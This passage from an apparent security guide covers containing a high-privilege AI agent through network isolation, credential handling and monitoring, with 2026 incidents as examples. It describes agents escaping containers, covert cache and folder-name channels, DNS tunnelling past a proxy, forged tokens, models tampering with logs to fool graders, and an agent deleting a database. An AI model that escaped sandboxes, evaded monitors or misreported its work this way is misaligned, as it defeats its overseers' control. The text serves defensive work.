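The last column shows where a program might get past each barrier. A program in a container opens files, starts other programs and sends data through requests to the host's kernel, and Linux accepts more than 300 types of request. Every container on the machine shares that kernel, so a flaw in handling one type of request can expose them all. A program in a virtual machine sends these requests to that machine's own kernel. Exploiting a flaw there gives it control of only the virtual machine, and it needs another flaw, in the hypervisor, to get out. The hypervisor accepts far fewer types of request, so there are fewer places for such a flaw.

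According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape one of the package store's containers and take over its host machine. If that container had run in its own virtual machine, the same flaw would have given them control of only that virtual machine. Patching the kernel promptly would probably have stopped them too, but patching can't stop an agent that finds an unpublished flaw.

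Virtual machines are not perfectly separate either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes a later test in which two agents in separate virtual machines on one host exchanged secrets without a network link or shared files. One agent changed the contents of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and the other detected the change by timing its own reads. Researchers had shown such a channel between rented machines in Amazon's cloud in 2017. The channel needs two cooperating programs, and in most of its tests of hidden channels OpenAI directed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol. The shop has only one agent, so it can probably ignore this risk, but a laboratory that has to keep hundreds of agents apart may need to put the riskiest ones on separate hosts.

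### Default-deny egress

With default-deny egress, a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except what a rule permits. The alternative, blocking known bad destinations, fails as soon as the component contacts one that isn't on the list.

A rule can identify a destination by its network address, but addresses change, and large hosting companies put many sites behind one address. Operators therefore often send web traffic through a proxy, which can check the site's name and limit what a request may do. For instance, the shop's proxy could let the build machine download from one package site but not upload to it.

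A component that is allowed to reach a destination can do whatever visitors can do there, which may include opening accounts and posting files. In May, OpenAI's agents set up their relay on Hugging Face's site this way, through a permitted proxy. An outgoing connection can also let outside traffic in. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with tunnelling services, which pass traffic from the internet to a private machine. According to OpenAI, the model used one to try to make a server in its test environment reachable from outside. The attempt failed, and the institute considered it unsanctioned.

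### Indirect paths through shared services

The rule "this workload has no internet access" usually covers only direct connections. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's package store had internet access only to download and install packages, but agents in the sandboxes made it send other requests on their behalf. This broke no firewall rule, because the rules allowed the sandboxes to contact the store and the store to contact the internet.

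The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into a network address, can provide a similar path. When a company's DNS resolver has no record of a name, it normally sends a query to servers outside the company and receives a reply. Operators who block all web traffic may still leave this route open, because very little software works without name lookup.

A cache, which keeps copies of files for later callers, can pass a component's files to other systems. From 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package store to save their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any test target that then started from the image under that name would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

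Logging services accept text from every workload. If workloads can also read the logs, the logs can be used to pass messages between them. Anything a component writes to the logs also leaves the company if an outside firm stores them.

Two workloads that both write to a store and read from it can communicate even when the network forbids any connection between them. Workload A writes a file and workload B reads it. The firewall permits this because each workload connects only to the store. A store with *n* users connects every pair of them, or *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The roughly 1,200 agents on July's main message board formed about 720,000 pairs, although the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

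Workloads may still exchange messages when ordinary files are forbidden, because anything that one workload can change and another can observe can carry a message. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, the agents put their messages in folder names. In the later tests, agents also communicated through the timing of writes to shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared cache of security certificates.

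The zero-trust approach, which NIST described in 2020 guidance, gives a request no extra trust for coming from inside the company's network. OpenAI's rebuilt store, which gave year-long tokens to anonymous callers, would have failed that standard. But checking identities alone doesn't block an indirect path, since the agents wrote their first notes with a valid credential. The shop would be safer with a read-only store of approved packages that never fetches anything on request, and a separate job, which the agent can't control, to add new packages.

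### A workload must be unable to alter its own boundary

If a component can change the rules that confine it, those rules work only as long as it doesn't change them. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created load balancers that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

No identity that the component can obtain should be able to change the component's firewall rules, routes, name-lookup settings, load balancers or links to other networks. The release agent breaks this rule because its code runs on a build machine whose cloud role can change network rules. The shop should move that permission to a role that the build machine can't use. Cloud providers also let a company set limits on an account that the account's own administrators can't lift, which helps if the component becomes an administrator.

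The firewall also has to run somewhere the component can't take over. A program with full control of a host can switch off a firewall on that host, but not one at the cluster's gateway. This is presumably why OpenAI's outbound controls kept working on 9 July after an agent had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox.

Many companies also write their network rules as files in a code base, and a pipeline applies them. An agent that can merge changes to those files can change what it can reach, even if it has no network permissions. The shop should keep the files in a separate code base that the release agent can't change. If a deployment needs a new connection, the agent can ask for it and an engineer can add it.

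### OpenAI's new network and the incident of 20 September

OpenAI published its redesign on 26 August, with some of the work still under way. The redesign starts from the assumption that a workload, a service or a whole machine may be compromised. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the cluster have separate network controls, so that one failure shouldn't open a way out. OpenAI also began isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services. High-risk workloads are not allowed any internet access, direct or indirect, and gateways and firewalls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

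Twenty-five days later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet through DNS. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives OpenAI's account. The agent had to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines and then a public chatbot, which the web proxy blocked. But the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet, and a gap in its filtering let the agent use it to exchange messages with a chatbot. After a successful test question, the agent sent 18 more, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the web.

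The proxy worked, so the failure was in DNS filtering. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. This suggests that neither layer of the August design had blocked the DNS route. Two layers protect a path only if both inspect it. OpenAI also limited DNS lookups to approved names. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that it limited them to approved record types as well.

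The practical harm seems to have been small, but OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its argument that the training was safe to run) that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent acted as it did even though the training signal already penalised that behaviour. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company has said it will not resume training the model involved. On 23 October it announced that it now trains its most advanced models, and runs most evaluations, without live internet access. Agents practise browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages. The system still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs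 to run and monitor its experiments. OpenAI plans to keep the policy until better safeguards justify broader access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards. The policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that another internal model wrote its own network code after its sandbox proxy failed, and probed Amazon cloud services to try to reach the internet. A cloud provider's services are shared services too, so they belong on the list of possible paths.

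In each of these cases, the agent looked for another route after a permitted tool stopped being useful. OpenAI's review of earlier training also found that agents probed their environment most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An operator can therefore reduce attempts to get past the boundary by keeping the permitted tools working, but it can't rely on this because tools will sometimes break.

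### How well do the layers hold?

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents running its most capable models attack its own design. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary or communicate between isolated environments. They worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure and had access to its source code, settings and notes on possible weaknesses. OpenAI says the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

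The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement published by The Tribune, it also says it found no way out that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are hard to use, or that the monitors would notice, could therefore remain.

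Some of the tests assumed that the inner layers had already failed. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and the testers checked whether it could still reach the internet. This is a good way to test an outer layer, because an agent that starts inside the sandbox may never reach that layer.

The results list weaknesses but don't show how often the repaired layers would fail, so the shop couldn't use them to claim a 1,000-fold risk reduction. OpenAI also judged its own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research separately reported new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October and had not verified its fixes. Still, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the number of escapes. The exercise is good evidence against relying on any one layer, including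 virtual machines, and weaker evidence that the layers together are now strong enough.

### What isolation costs

Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it also paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because of its next model's hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

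A full air gap, meaning no physical connection to the internet, would cost much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his remarks, which he made to Fortune.)

The network boundary can delay the shop's deployments. If the release agent needs two new packages a week and an engineer takes four hours to approve each one, deployments wait up to eight hours a week. These numbers are invented, but the shop can measure its own by counting the harmless requests the boundary blocks and timing how long each exception takes to approve. If the delays become too annoying, someone will probably add the kind of broad exception the shop was trying to avoid.

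### Testing what the component can reach

In a reachability analysis, the tester uses the live settings to work out where traffic from the component can end up, following connections as the access graph follows rights. The tester checks whether each system forwards requests, stores data that others can read or runs code supplied by callers. If it does any of these, the tester adds the systems that can be reached through it. A check that looked only for a rule letting the component connect directly to the internet would have passed OpenAI's sandboxes in July.

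This is what the analysis might find for the release agent, whose code runs on the build machine:

| Permitted connection | Where it can lead | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | Public package sites, and other workloads that use the store | Provide a read-only store that a separate job fills |
| Name lookup | Outside servers | Answer only for approved names |
| Logging service | The firm that stores the logs, and anyone who can read them | Let the machine add entries but not read them, and limit their size |
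| Cloud control plane | The agent's own network rules | Remove the right to change them |
| Production servers | Every visitor to the web shop | Keep customer records away from the agent, and review its code |

Segmentation can't close the last path, because the agent's job is to publish code on a public website and it could put stolen data on a web page. The shop has to rely on other controls for that path.

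The analysis can miss a path if the settings are incomplete or a service behaves differently from its description, so the operator also needs to test with real traffic. The operator does this with a probe, a small program that runs in the component's environment and regularly tries to contact an outside server the operator owns. The probe should try to reach the server directly, through name lookups and through every shared service. The operator then checks the server's records, because a request may get through even when the probe reports a failure. Two probes in separate workloads should also try to pass each other a random number through every service they share.

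A single attempted connection before a test can reveal some gaps, such as an open route to the internet. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at a security vendor, discusses recent incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. In some of these, configuration errors had left routes to the internet open while the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

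Probes have to run often because settings change. If a gap can open at any time, it stays open on average for half the interval between tests, which is about 45 days with quarterly tests and 30 minutes with hourly ones. OpenAI's agents found a new way out of the rebuilt store in under 47 hours, so a quarterly test would very likely have come too late.

A probe only tries the routes its author thought of, but OpenAI's agents kept looking after their first attempts on the rebuilt store failed. The operator therefore also needs attackers to search for new routes, using a model at least as capable as the component. OpenAI has reserved computing power to do this continuously and now considers the results when deciding whether training may proceed, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The shop can't afford that, but it can give a strong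 model the build machine's access for a few days before each change of model and see what it can reach.

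## What happens if the component takes or leaks a secret?

Tests of the network boundary show where a component's traffic can go, but people with no connection to the component can use a secret it leaks. If the release agent pastes a cloud key into a public bug report, anyone who reads the report can use the key from their own computer, and shutting down the agent won't stop them.

### From creation to destruction

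A secret can leak as soon as someone creates it. If an engineer asks the agent to make a new cloud key, the cloud provider's reply puts the key into the conversation, where the model reads it. Setup guides can also cause leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that popular guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, show users how to put keys in a configuration file. It counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked. The shop can avoid both problems by having its secrets store create the key and give the agent only the key's name.

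Many companies store keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Programs the agent starts usually inherit these variables, so code the agent runs can read the keys. In April 2026 an attacker read environment variables belonging to customers of Vercel, a web-hosting company. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker had compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google account. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* adds that a Vercel employee had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. The customers had not marked the variables the attacker read as "sensitive", a Vercel setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

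Engineers sometimes deliver a key by pasting it into a prompt or a support ticket. The key then stays in the transcript, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions may copy it into its memory and repeat it during another user's task. GitGuardian found that 28 per cent of the leaks inside organisations in 2025 happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where an agent with search access can find the keys.

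When the agent uses a key, it may write it into a command that a log records, or into the code it generates. Code changes made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at about 2.4 times the human rate in August 2025, but at about the same rate by December, according to GitGuardian. (It also reports that 3.2 per cent of these changes leaked a secret over the whole year, which is hard to square with a monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 changes.)

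Renewal replaces a secret before it expires. The old version often keeps working for a while so that running programs don't break, and so does any leaked copy of it. If the new key goes into the same environment variable, a component that read the old key can also read the new one.

Revoking a secret makes the service that issued it reject it, while destroying a secret removes copies of it. Companies sometimes destroy copies without revoking the secret. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, because the stolen secrets might still open their production systems. GitGuardian found stores of container images that companies had accidentally left open to the public. Some companies closed them within weeks but did not revoke the credentials inside.

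### Four ways to give a component access

The simplest way to let the release agent use the shop's cloud account is to put a key in its environment variables. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that environment variables have no access control, no record of who read them and no expiry. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, but its point is correct. At Hugging Face, before the agents could run any code on a worker, they obtained its whole environment through a fault that only let them read files.

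The shop could instead keep the key in a vault, a store that checks who is asking and records each request. The agent has to hold the key to use it, so an agent the shop no longer controls can still copy it and fetch every other key its identity may read. One stored object at Hugging Face held 136 keys, and the agents got them all in one read, so a vault should check permission for each key separately. The vault's main advantage after a theft is that its records show which keys the agent took.

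With workload identity, the agent needs no long-lived key. The platform that runs the agent confirms its identity to the cloud provider, which issues a token that expires after, say, an hour. A lost agent can copy that token and request more for as long as the platform keeps confirming its identity. The platform also has to distinguish the agent from other software running alongside it. At Hugging Face, a worker could request the credentials of the machine it ran on, which carried more rights than its own. Hugging Face has since blocked such requests, according to Delinea.

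The fourth design is a proxy on another machine. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the request, attaches the credential and forwards it. The credential never reaches the agent, so the agent can't copy it or leak it in a log. The agent can still misuse the credential, because the proxy will attach it to any harmful request that its rules don't forbid. If the credential gives permission to delete a database and the proxy allows deletions, the agent can delete the database. But it can do this only while the proxy accepts its requests, so the shop can stop the misuse by disconnecting the agent.

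| Design | What a lost component can take | How long it works after the component is shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | The key and every other secret stored there | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Key from a vault | Every key its identity may fetch | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Short-lived token | The current token, and new ones while the component runs | Until the last token expires, here at most an hour |
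| Proxy | Nothing, if the credential stays out of the replies | Not at all |

A proxy fails to protect a credential if a service sends it back in its reply. OpenAI reports that its agents captured some credentials through "bearer reflection", a term that normally describes this fault. The proxy should therefore send each credential only to the service it belongs to and remove it from any reply. It also shouldn't identify the agent by a password, since the agent could leak that too.

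A proxy that holds many credentials is itself an attractive target. GitGuardian found a flaw at Smithery.ai, a company that hosts MCP servers (programs that connect models to tools). The flaw exposed one token with too many rights, which gave control of more than 3,000 servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers.

### How much a stolen secret is worth

The damage from a stolen secret depends on what it gives access to, how long it works and whether its holder can renew it. Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour token cuts the secret's lifetime by a factor of 2,160, but may not reduce the risk by as much. The shorter lifetime helps if the token leaks into a log that nobody reads until the next day, because it will have expired.

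The gain mostly disappears if the thief can renew the token. Suppose the shop needs 48 hours to notice a theft and respond. If the holder cannot renew the secret, then:

working time = time until expiry or revocation, whichever comes first

That gives 48 hours for a new 90-day key and at most one hour for the token. If the holder can renew it, then:

working time = time until the shop stops renewals + time left on the last token

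Now the token works for up to 49 hours, slightly longer than the key, because some systems can't cancel a token before it expires. An outsider who copies only the token has access for up to one hour. A hijacked agent that is still running has access for up to 49 hours, and so does an outsider who has a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that its holder can exchange for new access tokens.

The shop therefore has to limit renewal as well as lifetime. If deployments take 20 minutes, the platform could issue one token for each approved deployment and refuse to renew it. An agent that goes wrong between deployments would then have no valid token.

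### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 someone used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to take data from hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The thefts began when an outsider got into Salesloft's GitHub account; the AI did not cause them. Salesloft said the intruder had access to the account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*).

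Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from at least 8 to 18 August. They think the attacker, who searched the stolen data for cloud keys, passwords and other tokens, mainly wanted more credentials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

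According to a timeline published by one victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days exploring it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, so even a token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough.

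Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, three days after the attacker had finished with Cloudflare and three days before Cloudflare learned of the problem. Revoking those tokens did not disable the secrets in the stolen text. Cloudflare's customers had pasted some into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them, more than a week after the theft. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues widened their warning to all tokens stored in or connected to Drift, because the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection.

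Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its third-party connections every week. The attacker waited about 109 hours between the first login and the main theft, so a weekly replacement at a random point in the week would have had a 65 per cent chance (109 ÷ 168 hours) of falling between the two. But it would have helped only if the attacker could no longer take the new token from Drift. The chance would also have been lower against a faster attacker.

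### Signing keys

Many services, like OpenAI's package store, accept any token signed with the right key. The token contains the holder's identity and permissions and its own expiry time, so a thief who has the signing key can choose all three. Shorter token lifetimes therefore don't help, and neither does revoking the thief's tokens one by one.

Delinea calls a stolen signing key, which lets a thief forge access tokens, a "credential factory". The forged tokens look genuine, so it is hard to find out what the thief did with them. Delinea writes that the tokens forged with Hugging Face's key were only seen being used to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI describes an agent that used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

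The remedy is to replace the signing key and make every service reject the old one. This also invalidates all the genuine tokens, so every program and user needs a new one, and companies tend to postpone the replacement. It is better to keep the key in a separate signing service, where no component can read it, and have the service sign only tokens that meet fixed rules, such as a maximum lifetime of an hour. A lost component could still request tokens within those rules, so the signing service has the same limit as the credential proxy.

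The release agent may be able to reach a signing key that nobody thinks of as part of its job. Many web shops' production servers hold the key that signs customers' logins. The agent's code runs on those servers, so it could read the key and log in as any customer.

### How many secrets leak, and how quickly people use them

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Public code changes grew by 42.7 per cent, so secrets per change fell by about 6 per cent. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent to about 1.28 million, but GitGuardian also added many detectors for these services that year, so better detection may explain some of the rise.

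GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. A year earlier the figure was nearly 70 per cent, so companies had revoked only about one in 12 of the remaining secrets since then. Better detection cannot explain why so many still work. GitGuardian says teams are afraid of breaking something if they replace a credential, because the same one often sits in several build systems and code bases.

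Incident timelines are more useful for judging speed. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a leaked credential for an outside service at 18:14 and were using it by 18:59. Delinea reports that at Hugging Face, an agent used a password that never expired to log in to an internal database six minutes after taking full control of a machine. These were successful attacks by fast agents, so they were probably quicker than most abuse of leaked secrets. But a high-privilege component may be just as fast, in which case a company that needs a day to revoke a password would be too late.

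### Revoking everything the component could have taken

An operator can't revoke a secret it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. For each secret, this should state what it opens, which components can read it, who can revoke it and what will stop working as a result. The order in which staff revoke the secrets matters too:

1. Disable the component's identity, so that it can't fetch secrets or renew tokens.
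2. Replace any signing key it could have read, and revoke its refresh tokens.
3. Revoke its remaining keys and tokens, and end its open sessions.
4. Remove any accounts, keys and permissions it created.
5. Search everything it could read for more secrets, and revoke those.
6. Issue new secrets, but only to a rebuilt machine.

If the shop revoked the agent's current token before disabling its identity, the agent could request another. If it put new secrets on the old machine, an intruder still there could read them. Cloudflare followed a similar order. It disabled the Drift account, revoked its secrets and removed all of Salesloft's software before reconnecting other services with new secrets.

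Revoking a leaked secret at the service that issued it disables every copy at once. Deleting copies is no substitute, because a search can miss some. Malicious software packages called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from 6,943 machines, 59 per cent of which were automated build machines like the one that runs the release agent's code. GitGuardian analysed the stolen secrets and found each working one in about eight places on the same machine. If a search has a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, it will find all eight only about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸).

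One surviving copy of a secret can still undo the whole effort if that secret can create other credentials, like the signing-key material that agents found in OpenAI's package store on 19 July. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running there once they had this material.

The shop should rehearse revocation on its live systems, because this shows which programs depend on a secret without being listed as users of it. Staff revoke one secret, try an old copy on every service that used to accept it, and time how long it takes for all of them to refuse it. Suppose the agent can reach 40 secrets and replacing each takes 15 minutes by hand. The whole job would take ten hours, though a script could probably do most of it in minutes.

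### Decoy credentials as alarms

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives no access and sets off an alarm when someone tries to use it. The shop could put one in the build machine's environment and another in a configuration file. No program needs these keys, so false alarms should be rare. An agent that gets an authentication error and starts trying other credentials, as one of Anthropic's did, might trigger the alarm before it finds a real key.

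Decoy keys work only if a thief tries them, and there is some evidence that thieves do. On 9 August 2025 the attacker in the Drift case tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was invalid. If it had been a decoy, Cloudflare would have had more than three days' warning before the first login to its Salesforce account, though Cloudflare doesn't know where the attacker got the token.

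Suppose a thief tries keys in random order until one opens the database. If *d* of the keys are decoys, the chance of trying at least one decoy before that is *d* ÷ (*d* + 1), however many other keys there are. The chance is 67 per cent with two decoys and 80 per cent with four. But a capable model may not choose at random. If it can read the shop's code or security notes, it may recognise the decoys, so the shop should keep the list of them out of its reach. Decoys also can't reveal a component that misuses only the credential it was given. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but has not described how they work.

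The assumed-compromise test can measure all of this at once. The testers collect every secret the release agent can read, and the shop then shuts down the agent and carries out its revocation plan. An hour later, the testers try each secret from a computer outside the company. Any secret that still works is a failure, and if it isn't in the inventory, the inventory has failed too.

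## Can monitoring stop the component before the harm is done?

Even a monitor that misses nothing can't prevent harm if the response comes too late. A decoy key can raise an alarm within seconds, but the shop will still lose data unless a person or a program stops the release agent before it deletes anything from the database.

### What a monitor can observe

Monitoring of AI agents draws mainly on five kinds of record:

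| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Could the component influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and control-plane records | Which identity asked for which secret, role or machine, and whether the platform agreed | The reason for the request, and activity inside a machine | It can act under a stolen identity, and it can switch the records off if it gains the right to |
| Network flows | Which machines exchanged traffic, when and how much | The content of encrypted traffic, and where traffic goes after it passes through a shared service | It can choose its route, but can't edit records that a separate gateway keeps |
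| Host sensors | Programs starting, files opening and rights changing on one machine | Activity on other machines and in cloud services | Yes, if it takes full control of the machine |
| Tool calls | What the agent asked each tool to do | What a script does once the agent has started it, and any use of credentials outside the tools | Yes, if the agent's own software keeps the record; no, if a separate gateway does |
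| Written reasoning | The apparent purpose of an action | Purposes the model doesn't write down, and anything an outsider does with its credentials | Yes, because the model writes all of it |

No single source of records covers a whole intrusion. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, worked out which records could have revealed each stage of the break-in at Hugging Face. Sensors on a worker could catch an agent collecting credentials there, and the later use of those credentials would appear in the cluster's and cloud provider's records. Elastic also advises companies to keep these alarms on for agents they have approved. The release agent will start programs all day, so an alarm on every new program would be useless, but the agent has no reason to read another system's cloud keys.

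A record is independent evidence only if something outside the component writes it and the component can't change it. If the release agent logs "deployment finished, no data deleted", the entry shows only that the model produced that sentence. The database's own log shows whether any rows were deleted. In training runs before the July incident, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts it found affected the records that its graders and monitors use, presumably because the models couldn't access those records.

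Host sensors are less secure in this respect because they run on the machine they monitor. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for such sensors. The shop should therefore send sensor data directly to a separate account that the agent can't enter, and raise an alarm if a sensor stops reporting.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces while working out what to do. It can show whether an agent is deleting a table by mistake or to get around a rule, which network records cannot. OpenAI found that the models it investigated wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator should therefore stop a run if the reasoning contains a plan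 to break a rule, but should not ignore a suspicious action in another record just because the reasoning looks innocent. The shop may have little reasoning to check, because model providers often show customers only a summary.

Checking each action separately can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Suppose the release agent copies the customer table to test a new feature, asks for a new network connection, and then uploads its test data. Each step could be part of a normal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that worked alone for long periods. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

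### The timing test

Monitoring can prevent a harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

Response time is counted from the first step that the monitor could recognise as wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November it introduced a central stop system, and OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest time between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. These three periods add up to about 61 minutes.

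At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator access on several clusters, so a 61-minute response would easily pass the test.

But the 30-minute notification goal runs from when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be later than when the activity happens. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that for frontier training runs and internal coding work, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn, which can be long, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. The whole response would then take up to 91 minutes, which still passes.

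The result also depends on which harm the operator wants to prevent. The agents extracted the key to Hugging Face's private network four hours and 11 minutes after their first command on a worker, so a 91-minute response could have prevented that too. But the first production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a worker disclosed them. The response would have been too slow to prevent that theft unless it had started from an earlier warning.

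The 30-minute decision limit might have made a large difference on 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. If staff had received the alert at once and followed the new rule, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the theft of the 956 secrets.

The same process can record a deletion that takes seconds but cannot stop it. At PocketOS the agent destroyed the database in nine seconds, while the process takes 61 minutes, about 400 times as long. Even if detection and decision were instant, the 35-second stop would come too late.

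To prevent a fast harm, an operator can hold a command until the monitor approves it, as Anthropic's auto mode does, so that the component's time to harm starts only after approval. This delays every command that needs a check, and a wrong approval still lets the harm through.

The other way is to slow the harm. Amazon's cloud, for example, deletes an encryption key only after a waiting period of at least seven days, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. The shop could put a similar delay on deleting its backups. To slow data theft, it could limit how fast any one identity can read customer records. The shop's assumed-compromise test allows a loss of at most 100 records, so with a 91-minute response, the limit would have to be about 66 records an hour (100 records in 91 minutes). That would be far too slow for a job that has to rewrite the whole table, so the shop would need to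 run such jobs under a separate identity that the agent can't use.

Monitoring can therefore prevent harm that needs many steps or several hours, and harm from any action that has to wait for approval. For other harm, it produces a record, which the shop still needs to find out what the agent took and which secrets to revoke. The shop also has to keep that record long enough to cover the whole intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in companies that may have kept their logs for only 90.

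### How fast intruders are, and how slowly companies notice

CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike's later threat-hunting report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. A 61-minute response is too slow for any of these, although moving to a second system is not yet serious harm.

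Companies usually take much longer than an hour to notice an intruder. Kutscher, an executive at the security firm Mandiant, reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. The affected organisation found the evidence first in only 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent.

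Both firms sell help against intruders, and their samples differ. Companies that catch intruders within minutes probably don't hire Mandiant, so the true median may well be lower than 14 days. But 14 days is almost 700 times the average of 29 minutes, and no plausible correction to the sample would close that gap. An operator that has never timed its detection shouldn't assume it takes minutes.

Criminal groups also hand over access to each other much faster now. According to Kutscher, the median time between one group getting in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises companies to treat minor alerts as signs of a serious intrusion to come. The port sweep at OpenAI on 27 June was one such alert. But following this advice takes a lot of work because most minor alerts mean nothing.

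### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's AI agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and few real monitors are this good.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9 per cent

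The monitor flags only one harmless action in 1,000, but harmful actions are so rare that more than 99 per cent of its alerts are false. If each alert takes a person ten minutes to review, the company needs 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Because almost every action they review will be harmless, they will probably start dismissing alerts as quickly as Claude Code users accept permission prompts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 100.

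CrowdStrike found that activity by AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity did, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an agent's normal work.

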